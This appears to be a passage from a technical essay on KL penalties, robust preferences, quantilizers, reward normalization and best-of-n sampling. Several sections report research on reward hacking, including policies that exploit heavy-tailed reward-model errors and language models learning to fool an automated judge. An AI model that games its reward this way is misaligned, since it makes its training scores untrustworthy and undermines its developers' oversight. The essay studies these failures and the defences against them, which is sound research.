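This sum is infinite, however strong the penalty is, if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in a language model's reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average score while staying as close to the default as one likes in KL divergence, even though their outputs are no better than the default's. Such a policy behaves normally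 almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. The higher that score is, the less often the policy has to produce such an output, and the smaller the KL divergence becomes.

The result is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the output's true quality. If that quality also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and most of their tests suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would move a chat model more than 13 nats from its default and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

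That is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they expect future reward models could have heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

A hedge against reward errors should also be compared with methods that reduce them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one such method, which steers training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate. The 2026 paper reports better results than with a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, including mathematics tasks where the model might otherwise learn to fool an automated judge.

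### Choosing the errors first

Researchers still use the duality to find out what an existing penalty protects against. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards to guide learning. A designer can also use the duality in the other direction, first deciding which errors are plausible and then deriving a penalty that protects against them.

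In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assumed that the true reward has a known correlation with the training reward, measured on the default policy's behavior. They then looked for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. The resulting penalty is related to the chi-squared divergence rather than KL. They tested the method in five environments. In the language-model environment, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the training reward and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true one.

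The new policies had better worst-case rewards than an earlier chi-squared method and roughly matched it on the true rewards. The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues measured the worst case over the same set of errors they had trained against. They also excluded from this measure episodes in which a policy did something the default never does, which are the cases where their adversary has no limits.

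A different adversary can remove the pull towards the default. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary that has a fixed budget for changing the rewards of a language model's possible responses and tries to maximize the agent's regret, the gap between the agent's payoff and the best payoff it could have had. In the version where the budget limits the total size of the changes, the adversary can maximize regret by using the whole budget to raise the reward of a single response that the agent has neglected.

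In the three-action example, an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret against this adversary always takes the drastic action if the budget is below 2. Taking two units off the drastic action, or adding them to the ambitious one, would only make the two equal, so a smaller budget can't make the agent regret its choice. The calculation doesn't use the default probability of 0.01.

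## An investor with costly attention and a doubtful prior

An investor can study the market before choosing an investment, but studying takes effort. She also may not trust her initial estimate of how likely each outcome is. Hansen, Miao and Xing (2025), in *Robust inattentive discrete choice*, combine both difficulties in one model with two KL terms, one for the information she uses and one for her doubts about that estimate, so we can see how each affects her choices.

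The term for doubt comes from the economics of ambiguity and applies to the probabilities of states of the world, not to the payoffs.

### Multiplier preferences

Suppose an action's payoff, U(s), depends on the state s, and the agent's best guess at the probabilities is a baseline belief m0(s). In 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed that an agent who doesn't fully trust this guess should value the action at

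V = minimum over m of { E_m[U] + theta KL(m, m0) }

Economists call these multiplier preferences. The agent evaluates an action using the belief m that minimizes the action's expected payoff plus a penalty for distance from the baseline. The positive number theta measures the agent's trust in the baseline. When theta is very large, m stays close to the baseline and the action's value is close to its ordinary average payoff.

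Nature's best choice makes each state's probability proportional to m0(s) exp(−U(s)/theta), which shifts probability towards the states with low payoffs. Substituting this belief back in gives

V = −theta log E[exp(−U/theta)]

with the average taken under the baseline.

In the three-action example, let the drastic action pay +5 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, so its average payoff is still 3. With theta at 5, its value is only 0.88. Nature raises the probability of the loss from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average payoff to −1.49. Nature's penalty then adds back 2.37.

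Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave axioms for a broader family called variational preferences, in which Nature's penalty can be almost any convex function of m. The family includes multiplier preferences and the older max-min rule, in which Nature chooses freely from a fixed set of beliefs. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that adding one axiom, the sure-thing principle, reduces the family to multiplier preferences. Under this principle, if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, that shared result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

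The principle has no obvious connection with KL. It implies that the agent ranks options by the average of some function of utility. Variational preferences also require that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. Up to a change of scale, the only functions that satisfy both requirements and allow for aversion to uncertainty are U itself, which means full trust, and −exp(−U/theta). Averaging the second gives the same ranking as the formula for V.

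But a risk-averse agent with no doubts could also rank options by the average of −exp(−U/theta). As Strzalecki notes, an observer therefore can't tell distrust from risk aversion using only choices among gambles with unknown odds. The observer also needs to offer gambles with known odds. The agent above would value the drastic action at 3 if a roulette wheel decided the result, with a known 80% chance of winning, but values it at 0.88 when 80% is only the agent's best guess. Strzalecki suggests measuring theta from how much people would give up to bet on Ellsberg's known mix of balls instead of the unknown one.

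In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) argue that these axioms don't capture the worry behind their original proposal. Their proposal concerned a decision-maker who fears that her models are wrong, while the axioms describe one who is unsure how much weight to give each model. The 2025 model therefore covers an investor who doesn't know which of two forecasts to believe, but not one who suspects that both are mistaken.

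### The same formula with opposite signs

The value of a KL-regularized choice is (1/beta) log E[exp(beta U)], where the expectation is taken over the default distribution. Replacing beta with −1/theta gives the formula for multiplier preferences. This change of sign moves the value from at or above the average utility under the default to at or below it.

Payoffs of 0, 1 and 3 with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.12. If these are the payoffs of three actions with those default probabilities, the agent's choice has a value of 0.297 when beta is 1. If they are the possible results of a single action, that action has a value of only 0.069 when theta is 1. The first value is above the average because the agent changes the probabilities to its own advantage, and the second is below it because Nature changes them to the agent's disadvantage. The penalty limits the agent's gain in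 the first case and its loss in the second, so a stronger penalty brings both values closer to 0.12.

The reward adversary belongs with the first case because it can't lower the agent's value below the default's average of 0.12.

*Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (2016) describes people's attitudes to unknown odds with a parameter that is negative for those who avoid ambiguity and positive for those who seek it out.

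### Two penalties in one problem

In the 2025 model, the investor chooses how often to take each action x in each state s, written p(x|s). Making her choices depend on the state requires information, and she incurs a cost of 1/beta for each nat of mutual information, I. Nature then picks the prior m. She solves

maximum over p, minimum over m: E[U(x,s)] − (1/beta) I(p, m) + theta KL(m, m0)

(Hansen and colleagues write lambda for 1/beta and xi for theta.) Her choices follow a softmax rule in each state:

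p(x|s) = q(x) exp(beta U(x,s)) / Z(s)

Here q(x) is the overall frequency of action x, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. After the cost of attention, her choice has a value in state s of

v(s) = (1/beta) log Z(s)

Nature's worst-case prior is proportional to m0(s) exp(−v(s)/theta), and the value of the whole problem is

−theta log( sum over s of m0(s) exp(−v(s)/theta) )

The model therefore uses the formula twice. The sign is positive within each state, where the investor chooses, and negative across states, where Nature chooses.

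Theta doesn't appear in the softmax rule, so distrust affects her choices only through her default, q. This default is the average of p(x|s) under the worst-case prior, and it generally differs from the frequencies an observer would record. She doesn't believe the worst-case prior, which Hansen and colleagues describe as a device for finding a choice rule that holds up well if the baseline is wrong.

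The model reduces to simpler ones at the extremes. When theta is infinite, the investor trusts her prior and the model becomes ordinary rational inattention. When theta is zero, she guards against every possible prior. If attention has no cost, she sees the state and takes the best action in it, so her doubts about the prior don't matter. If the attention cost is too high for her to learn anything, she maximizes expected utility under the worst-case prior.

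### Three investments

One of the numerical examples in the paper has two states, equally likely under the baseline, and three options:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Two | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An investor who can't learn about the state takes option one when she trusts the prior. As theta falls, she shifts towards the safe option three, and in the limit she always takes it.

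Hansen and colleagues then let her buy information at 10 units of utility per nat, so beta is 0.1. Solving their equations gives these choices:

| Theta | Worst-case probability of state 1 | Takes option two in state 1 | Takes option two in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 | 29% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 65% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 83% | 37% |

She takes option one the rest of the time and never takes the safe option. Distrust of the prior makes her choose the option with the lowest average payoff more often, because the two risky options pay off in opposite states and an investor with some information about the state can do fairly well in both states. Even with theta close to zero, her choice rule is worth about 5.66 in either state after the cost of attention, more than the sure payoff of 5.

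Risk aversion has a very different effect. When Hansen and colleagues removed the distrust and made the investor moderately risk-averse instead, she stopped taking option two. With more risk aversion, she took only the safe option and acquired no information. This comparison is a little unfair, because changing the curvature of the utility function also changes the size of the attention penalty relative to the payoffs. With a fixed limit on information instead of a fixed penalty per unit, she kept using option one even at high levels of risk aversion.

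Distrust can also lead an agent to take actions that it would otherwise ignore. In another of their problems, exactly one of several options is good, and the agent can use attention to find out which. Suppose three options have baseline chances of 90%, 9% and 1% of being the good one, the good one is worth 3 more than the others, and beta is 1. An agent that trusts these chances never takes the third option, because looking for such a rare case isn't worth the attention. A distrustful agent with theta at 1 takes the third option about 41% of the time when that option is the good one.

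### Separating distrust from inattention

An observer who knows the investor's payoffs and sees her choices in each state can distinguish the effects of beta and theta. In the investment example, the odds of taking option one rather than option two are 8.2 times as high in state 2 as in state 1. This ratio depends only on beta and the payoffs, so the observer can use it to infer the cost of attention. Theta changes how often the investor takes each option overall.

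That shift alone doesn't prove distrust. An investor who fully trusted a prior of 63% for state 1 would make the same choices as in the row for theta at 10. An observer could tell the two investors apart by swapping the payoffs of the two states. The distrustful investor's worst-case prior would then give 63% to state 2, while the trusting investor's prior would still give 63% to state 1. Hansen and colleagues show that a distrustful agent may pass or fail standard tests of rational inattention, which assume that the observer knows the agent's prior. They leave open how best to test their own model.

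They also point out that in the problem with one good option, lowering theta and the price of attention together can leave behaviour unchanged. This is because they express the payoffs as multiples of the price of attention, so lowering that price also shrinks the payoffs. The equivalence is only a change of units, so it isn't a serious obstacle to measuring either parameter. With fixed payoffs, lowering the price of attention makes the agent's choices depend more on the state, and no change in theta can offset that.

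*Rational Inattention with Ambiguity Aversion* (Fabbri, 2024) combines costly attention and a doubtful prior in a different way. It uses smooth ambiguity, in which the agent assigns a probability to each of several possible distributions over states and gives extra weight to those under which it expects to do badly. The cost of information depends only on the average of these distributions, so two agents with the same average have the same cost function, however much they dislike ambiguity. In the model of Hansen and colleagues, by contrast, Nature's choice of prior also affects the information cost.

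The result is a softmax rule with an extra factor, k(s):

p(x|s) proportional to q(x) exp(beta k(s) U(x,s))

Ambiguity makes k(s), which is otherwise 1 in every state, higher in states that are likely under the distributions the agent fears. The agent then behaves as if beta were higher in those states and is more attentive there.

Fabbri illustrates this with two urns. The first holds only red balls, and the second holds green and purple balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and the agent bets either on "red or green" or on "purple". Red and green balls give the same payoffs, so in the model of Hansen and colleagues the agent bets the same way whichever is drawn. Fabbri's agent may treat them differently, because only the green ball comes from the urn with the unknown mix.

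An experiment could detect this difference. Fabbri cites one by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh in which people responded differently to states with identical payoffs. But they may have done so because some states were harder to recognize than others, an explanation that doesn't require ambiguity aversion.

### A planner with two parameters

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, had already combined the two KL terms for multi-step tasks. One term limits how far the agent's policy moves from its default, and the other how far its beliefs about the environment move from those it has learned from data. The second term can make the agent pessimistic or optimistic, depending on its sign.

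They tested the method in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. Some squares pushed the agent in a direction it couldn't predict. One set of routes crossed these squares and another avoided them, and each set included a wide corridor and a shorter, narrow one next to the holes.

The two parameters controlled different parts of the agent's route. Pessimistic agents avoided the unpredictable squares, and optimistic agents crossed them. Agents with a strong penalty on their actions used the wide corridors because their own random moves might have sent them into a hole in the narrow ones, not because they had doubts about the environment. Agents with a weaker penalty took the shorter routes.

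Grau-Moya and colleagues also let the agent update its beliefs whenever it entered an unpredictable square. With enough data, the belief parameter no longer affects performance, because the agent has learned how those squares behave, but the penalty on actions keeps reducing the agent's reward as long as beta stays fixed. They ran this second experiment only with optimistic agents, which had a reason to explore. A pessimistic agent might avoid the squares, collect no data about them and remain pessimistic.

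### What the action penalty leaves out

Their method values each action separately before applying the softmax rule, and the same procedure works for the three-action example. The routine and ambitious actions have certain payoffs of 0 and 1, and the drastic action pays +5 or −5 as before. With beta at 1, the results are:

| Theta | Value of the drastic action | Probability of the drastic action |
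|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 3.00 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 2.56 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.021 |
| 1 | −3.39 | 0.0003 |

When theta is 5, the drastic action is worth slightly less than the ambitious one, so reducing the penalty on actions would now lead the agent towards the ambitious action.

These numbers assume that each action is valued separately. In the model of Hansen and colleagues, Nature chooses one prior for the agent's whole policy. An agent that rarely takes the drastic action loses little in expectation if that action fails, so Nature has less reason to accept the penalty for a pessimistic prior. With theta at 5, the probability of the drastic action would fall only to 0.108.

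Without the second KL term, the chance of losing 5 makes no difference to the agent. A stronger penalty on actions is a poor substitute for that term. Lowering beta to about 0.255 would also reduce the drastic action's probability to 0.021, but it would cut the ambitious action's probability from 0.182 to 0.112, even though nothing about that action is in doubt. Distrust with theta at 5 instead raises the ambitious action's probability to 0.209.

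Because the drastic action has the highest average payoff, no value of beta makes the agent take it less often than the default, which takes it 1% of the time. The action penalty alone therefore can't correct a default that takes a dangerous action too often. With theta at 1, however, the agent takes the drastic action about three times in 10,000.

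## The same agent with its stakes multiplied

In the three-action example, the utilities have so far been 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the decision becomes k times as important, so that every utility U(x) becomes k U(x). The agent's objective is then

E_p[kU] − (1/beta) KL(p, p0) = k × ( E_p[U] − (1/(k beta)) KL(p, p0) )

The k in front doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying the stakes by k has the same effect as multiplying beta by k.

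With beta at 1, doubling the stakes raises the probability of the drastic action from 0.149 to 0.72, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.996. The penalty for taking that action every time stays at 4.6, which is more than the original utility of 3 but less than the doubled utility of 6 or the quadrupled utility of 12. A fixed penalty therefore restrains the agent least when the stakes are highest. Penalties such as chi-squared slow this change but don't prevent it.

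Changing the units doesn't change the agent's behavior. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that utility and cost share the same units, so converting the utilities from dollars to cents requires converting the penalty too. Behavior changes only if the stakes rise while the penalty per nat stays the same.

Higher stakes also make the agent's mistakes more harmful and more frequent. Suppose the agent assigns the drastic action a utility of 3 when its true utility is −10, and both numbers scale with the stakes. The softmax agent's average true utility is −1.3 at the original stakes and −14.2 when they double, because each drastic action does twice as much harm and the agent takes it almost five times as often.

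### Limits instead of penalties

A designer could instead set a fixed limit, in nats, on how far the policy can be from the default, similar to Gottwald and Braun's limit on information processing. Doubling every utility doubles the expected utility of every permitted policy, so the same policy remains the best. With a limit of 0.333 nats, the agent takes the drastic action 15% of the time whatever the stakes. The beta that corresponds to this limit falls from 1 to 1/2 when the stakes double and to 1/4 when they quadruple. If the drastic action is really worth −10, doubling the stakes only doubles the average loss, to 2.6.

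The limit also holds if only the drastic action's utility rises. With a limit of 0.333 nats, the agent can take that action at most about 17% of the time, however high its utility.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the default distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The agent goes down the ranking until the default probabilities add up to q, counting only as much of the last action's probability as fits. It then drops all the other actions and divides the probabilities it kept by q.

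In the example, the drastic and ambitious actions make up exactly the top tenth of the default. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore takes the drastic action 10% of the time and the ambitious one 90% of the time, and never takes the routine one. Only the ranking of the actions by utility matters, so the policy would be the same whether the drastic action's utility were 6 or 3,000.

A quantilizer cannot raise any action's probability above 1/q times its default probability. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility possible under such a cap. The cap limits the maximum of log(p/p0), while the KL limit restricts its average.

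The cap guarantees a limit on the expected harm from effects that the designer left out of the utility function. If every action does some amount of hidden harm, possibly none, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the default's, and nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. The guarantee weakens over long sequences of choices. If each of ten choices can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on a well-chosen default.

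Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the training reward differed from the true one. In one of them, the training reward measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, while the true reward depended on how long it kept going and how far it travelled. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the training reward exploited it and earned lower true rewards than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in video pinball. Pinball was the only task to which Carey's theoretical guarantee applied, because the guarantee requires an upper limit on the part of the reward that the designer left out.

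The stakes don't affect a quantilizer's choices only if q stays fixed. Suppose a designer knows that hidden costs average at most 0.03 under the default, and chooses q to maximize the guaranteed payoff, E[U] − 0.03/q. Choosing q this way turns the limit back into a penalty. The best q is 0.1, which guarantees 0.9. If the utilities double and the hidden costs don't, the best q falls to 0.01 and the agent always takes the drastic action. If the hidden costs double too, the best q stays at 0.1.

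### Limits and penalties on Nature

The models in which Nature picks the worst beliefs can also use either a limit or a penalty. The max-min rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler uses a limit, since Nature must choose from a fixed set of beliefs. Suppose the drastic action pays +5 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails, and the agent knows only that the chance of success is between 55% and 90%. Its worst-case expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 for the ambitious action. Doubling the stakes turns these values into 1 and 2, so their order stays the same.

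The stakes matter with multiplier preferences, which penalize Nature instead of limiting it. With theta at 5 and a baseline success rate of 80%, the drastic action is worth 0.88. Doubling the stakes makes it a gamble between +10 and −10 with a baseline average of 6, but its value falls to −2.3 because Nature raises the probability of failure to 93%, instead of 65% at the original stakes. At half the original stakes, the drastic action is worth 1.02, about twice as much as the ambitious one. Raising the stakes can therefore reverse the agent's preference between the two actions.

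| Rule | What the numbers show | Original stakes | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, beta at 1 | Probability of the drastic action | 0.149 | 0.72 | 0.996 |
| KL limit of 0.333 nats | Probability of the drastic action | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Quantilizer, q at 0.1 | Probability of the drastic action | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Max-min, 55% to 90% | Value of drastic and ambitious | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
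| Multiplier, theta at 5 | Value of drastic and ambitious | 0.88 and 1 | −2.3 and 2 | −12 and 4 |

The general formula of Maccheroni and colleagues explains the last two rows. The value of an action is the minimum, over beliefs m, of E_m[U] + c(m), where c is the penalty on Nature. Multiplying the payoffs by k has the same effect on the ranking as dividing c by k. Under the max-min rule, c is zero for beliefs in the set and infinite for all others, so dividing it by k changes nothing. Under multiplier preferences, c is theta times the KL divergence, so the penalty becomes smaller relative to the payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the effect of a limit on the agent's policy, because the limit is a penalty that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it.

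Raising the stakes thus changes the agent's behavior under a penalty but not under a limit. Higher stakes make the agent bolder if the penalty applies to its policy, and more pessimistic if the penalty applies to Nature's beliefs. For an agent with both penalties, beta at 1 and theta at 5, the pessimism has the larger effect in this example, and doubling the stakes lowers the probability of the drastic action from 2.1% to 0.06%.

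This seems to conflict with the ambiguity reading of softmax, which also involves an adversary but makes the agent bolder as the stakes rise. The softmax adversary subtracts utility, with a penalty that depends on how much it subtracts, while Nature shifts probability. With beta at 1, the softmax adversary can subtract at most 4.6 from the drastic action, which is more than the action's whole value if it's worth 3 but less than half if it's worth 12. The same shift in probability does twice as much harm when the payoffs double.

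### Should beta change with the stakes?

On the information-cost reading, the effect of multiplying the stakes by k depends on what the agent gives up to think. If it uses electricity at a fixed price, beta should stay the same and the agent should think harder about more important decisions, as people spend longer choosing a house than lunch. If a deadline fixes how much the agent can process, beta falls in proportion to 1/k and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if delay becomes k times as expensive, as it does for a trader who loses twice as much per second in a market twice the size.

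On the ambiguity reading, the effect of multiplying the stakes by k depends on whether the errors in the utility estimates grow too. Softmax guards against errors whose size is inversely proportional to beta. If the actual errors stay the same size, as they might if they came from rounding, the agent can keep the same beta and favor higher-utility options more strongly, because the differences between its options have grown. If every error also grows by a factor of k, beta has to fall to beta/k to guard against them, and the policy stays the same.

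Proportional errors are probably more common. A forecaster who is typically wrong by 30% makes larger mistakes about larger sums. The errors could grow faster than the stakes if very important decisions are rare and the agent has little experience of them. If doubling the stakes quadruples the errors, beta should fall to a quarter of its old value, which lowers the probability of the drastic action from 15% to 4%.

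Greater caution at high stakes doesn't prove ambiguity aversion, because pressure could also make it harder to think. An experimenter would have to vary the stakes and the reliability of the estimates independently to distinguish the two explanations.

### What people do when they are paid more

Softmax with a fixed beta makes a testable prediction about how multiplying all of a game's payoffs changes play. Suppose the first player gets 9 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise, while the second gets 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium between perfectly rational players, the first chooses left half the time and the second chooses left 10% of the time. In quantal response equilibrium with beta at 1, those rates are about 89% and 31%. Multiplying all the payoffs by four moves them to about 74% and 13%, closer to the rational equilibrium.

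In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) looked for this effect in several similar two-player games with asymmetric payoffs and a single equilibrium in which both players randomize. They found little support for the predicted effect of payoff size. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fit the data significantly better.

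In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the stakes much further. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems on which people often make predictable mistakes, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another type for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130, randomly assigned by session. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

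Students offered the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question than those offered the smaller one, but their answers hardly improved. The only statistically significant gain was on trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. For the other types of question, the results ruled out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the type. Researchers whom Enke and colleagues surveyed had predicted that performance would rise by about 25% between the small and large bonuses.

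Even the improvement on the trick questions is hard to explain with a fixed price for thinking. The experimenters paid for only one of the two questions, so the large bonus added about $64 to the average reward for a correct answer. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.5, an increase of 0.41 in the natural log of the odds. If we treat dollars as utility and assume the same default in both groups, the softmax rule implies a price of about $160 per nat, more than a month's income. Yet the students offered the large bonus spent less than a minute longer on each question.

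Enke and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of such mistakes. They suggest that many students lacked the right way of looking at the problem more than they lacked effort. This fits a limit on what the students could work out better than it fits an information-processing cost, though time wasn't the limit, since nobody used all that was available. The experiment is a poor test of the ambiguity reading, because the students knew exactly what a correct answer would pay and rated their confidence on the trick questions at 6.2 out of 7 on average.

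People do respond to higher stakes in other settings. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger payoffs moved players closer to equilibrium, so the evidence from games is mixed. Extra effort may also help more in simpler tasks, such as the ball-counting that Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh used to study attention.

### When training removes the stakes

Developers of language models face the scaling problem whenever they choose the size of a reward. The standard training objective, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out, does not adjust the penalty when the rewards grow.

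But some current training methods rescale the rewards first. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), the model answers each question several times. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by k also multiplies the standard deviation by k, so the result stays the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

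*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) applies a KL-regularized softmax directly to returns rescaled in this way, with a uniform default over the candidates. Returns of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.77, and so do returns of 0, 100 and 300.

When rewards are normalized, a fixed beta acts on the original rewards like beta divided by their standard deviation. Multiplying the stakes by k therefore divides this effective beta by k. This is the right adjustment under the ambiguity reading when errors grow with the rewards. Under the information-cost reading, it matches the behavior of an agent with a fixed limit on information processing.

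However, normalization doesn't necessarily make the agent more cautious. In the three-action example, the default almost always takes the routine action, so utility under the default has a standard deviation of only 0.41. Dividing by 0.41 increases the utility gap between the routine and drastic actions from 3 to 7.4. With beta at 1, the agent then takes the drastic action 89% of the time, whatever the stakes.

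When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation depends only on the success rate. It is 0.5 if the model gets half its answers right, but about 0.1 if it gets 1% or 99% right. After normalization, one point of reward therefore counts as 2 in the first case and about 10 in the others. The KL penalty is weakest, relative to the original reward, on questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, even if those questions are unimportant.

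Normalizing each question separately also hides how bad a failure is. Suppose three of four answers to a question have a reward of 1 and the fourth has a reward of 0. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the fourth answer a normalized reward of −1.73. If that answer were disastrous and had a reward of −1,000, its normalized reward would still be −1.73. Dividing by a single standard deviation computed over a whole batch of questions would preserve the difference between an ordinary mistake on one question and a disaster on another, although multiplying every reward in the batch by the same positive number would still have no effect.

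## The same agent with more compute

Suppose a softmax agent can examine ten times as many options before it acts, but the stakes are the same and it has learned nothing new about what the options are worth. The agent should now move further from its default if the KL penalty reflects the limits on its computation, but its behavior should not change if the penalty reflects distrust of its utility estimates. Sampling methods are well suited to comparing these predictions because the amount of computation can be measured by the number of draws.

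### Drawing until an action is acceptable

An agent doesn't have to calculate the softmax probabilities to act on them. Ortega and colleagues describe a method known as rejection sampling, in which the agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability

exp( beta (U(x) − Umax) )

where Umax is the highest utility available. If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. The chance that a given draw produces action x and that the agent accepts it is p0(x) times this expression. That is proportional to p0(x) exp(beta U(x)), so the accepted actions follow the softmax rule exactly.

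In the three-action example with beta at 1, the agent always accepts the drastic action, accepts the ambitious one 14% of the time and accepts the routine one 5% of the time. The average number of draws is exp(beta Umax)/Z, which is about 15 here and 72 with beta at 2. As beta rises further, the average approaches 100, because the agent rejects almost everything except the drastic action, which comes up once in 100 draws.

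The drastic action's probability also grows by a factor equal to the average number of draws. An average of 15 draws raises it from 1% to 15%, and an average of 72 raises it to 72%. On the information-cost reading, a compute budget therefore sets beta, and the agent stays close to its default because it doesn't have enough compute for many draws.

The beta an agent can reach with a given number of draws depends on how rare the good options are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1, and the number of draws needed rose roughly in proportion to beta. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that the number can grow exponentially with beta, to about exp(beta × the range of utilities). With a range of 10 and beta at 1, that is about 22,000 draws, and doubling the number of draws would raise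 beta by only 0.07.

The agent also has to know Umax. If it guesses 5 instead of 3 in the example, it still follows the softmax policy but needs 110 draws. If it guesses 1, it accepts the first ambitious or drastic action it draws and takes the drastic one only 2.3% of the time.

Rejection sampling isn't the best strategy when each draw subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's payoff. An agent that remembers its earlier draws should stop once the expected gain from another draw is smaller than that deduction. The expected gain is 0.12 if the agent has seen only routine actions, and 0.02 once it has seen an ambitious one. With a deduction of 0.05 per draw, it should take the first ambitious or drastic action it finds, which is the drastic one 10% of the time. With any deduction below 0.02, it should keep drawing until it finds the drastic action. A smaller deduction therefore makes this agent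 more likely to act drastically too, but the probability rises in jumps.

### Keeping the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure has no beta parameter. In the three-action example, the system takes the drastic action whenever it appears at least once among the n draws, so the probability of taking it is 1 − 0.99^n.

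| n | Chance of the drastic action | KL divergence from the default | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4.60 | 5.91 |

The formula in the last column is a standard estimate of the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the default. The derivation replaces each answer's score with its percentile, u, among the default's answers. If no two answers tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n−1) log u, over best-of-n draws. Because log u averages −1/n over those draws, the result is log n − (n−1)/n.

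This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers used it as if it were always exact. It is exact when the scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, and nearly exact when every answer is so rare that the model is unlikely to produce the same one twice. If no answer has a probability above delta, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1) × delta. For example, if n is 100 and no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats.

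The formula can greatly overstate the divergence when there are few possible answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers. Always giving the better one produces a divergence from the default of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n rises. In the three-action example, the true divergence can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats.

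Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the actions, so multiplying the stakes has no effect on it. It can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of n, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But unlike q, n is also the compute budget, so the limit rises as the agent gets more compute.

The number of samples can stand in for beta. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing n from a Poisson distribution and adding one, so that there is always an answer to return. When scores are percentiles, the resulting policy is almost indistinguishable from softmax, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average score. For more than a few samples, the matching beta is close to the average number of samples, so doubling the compute roughly doubles beta.

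### What more compute should do

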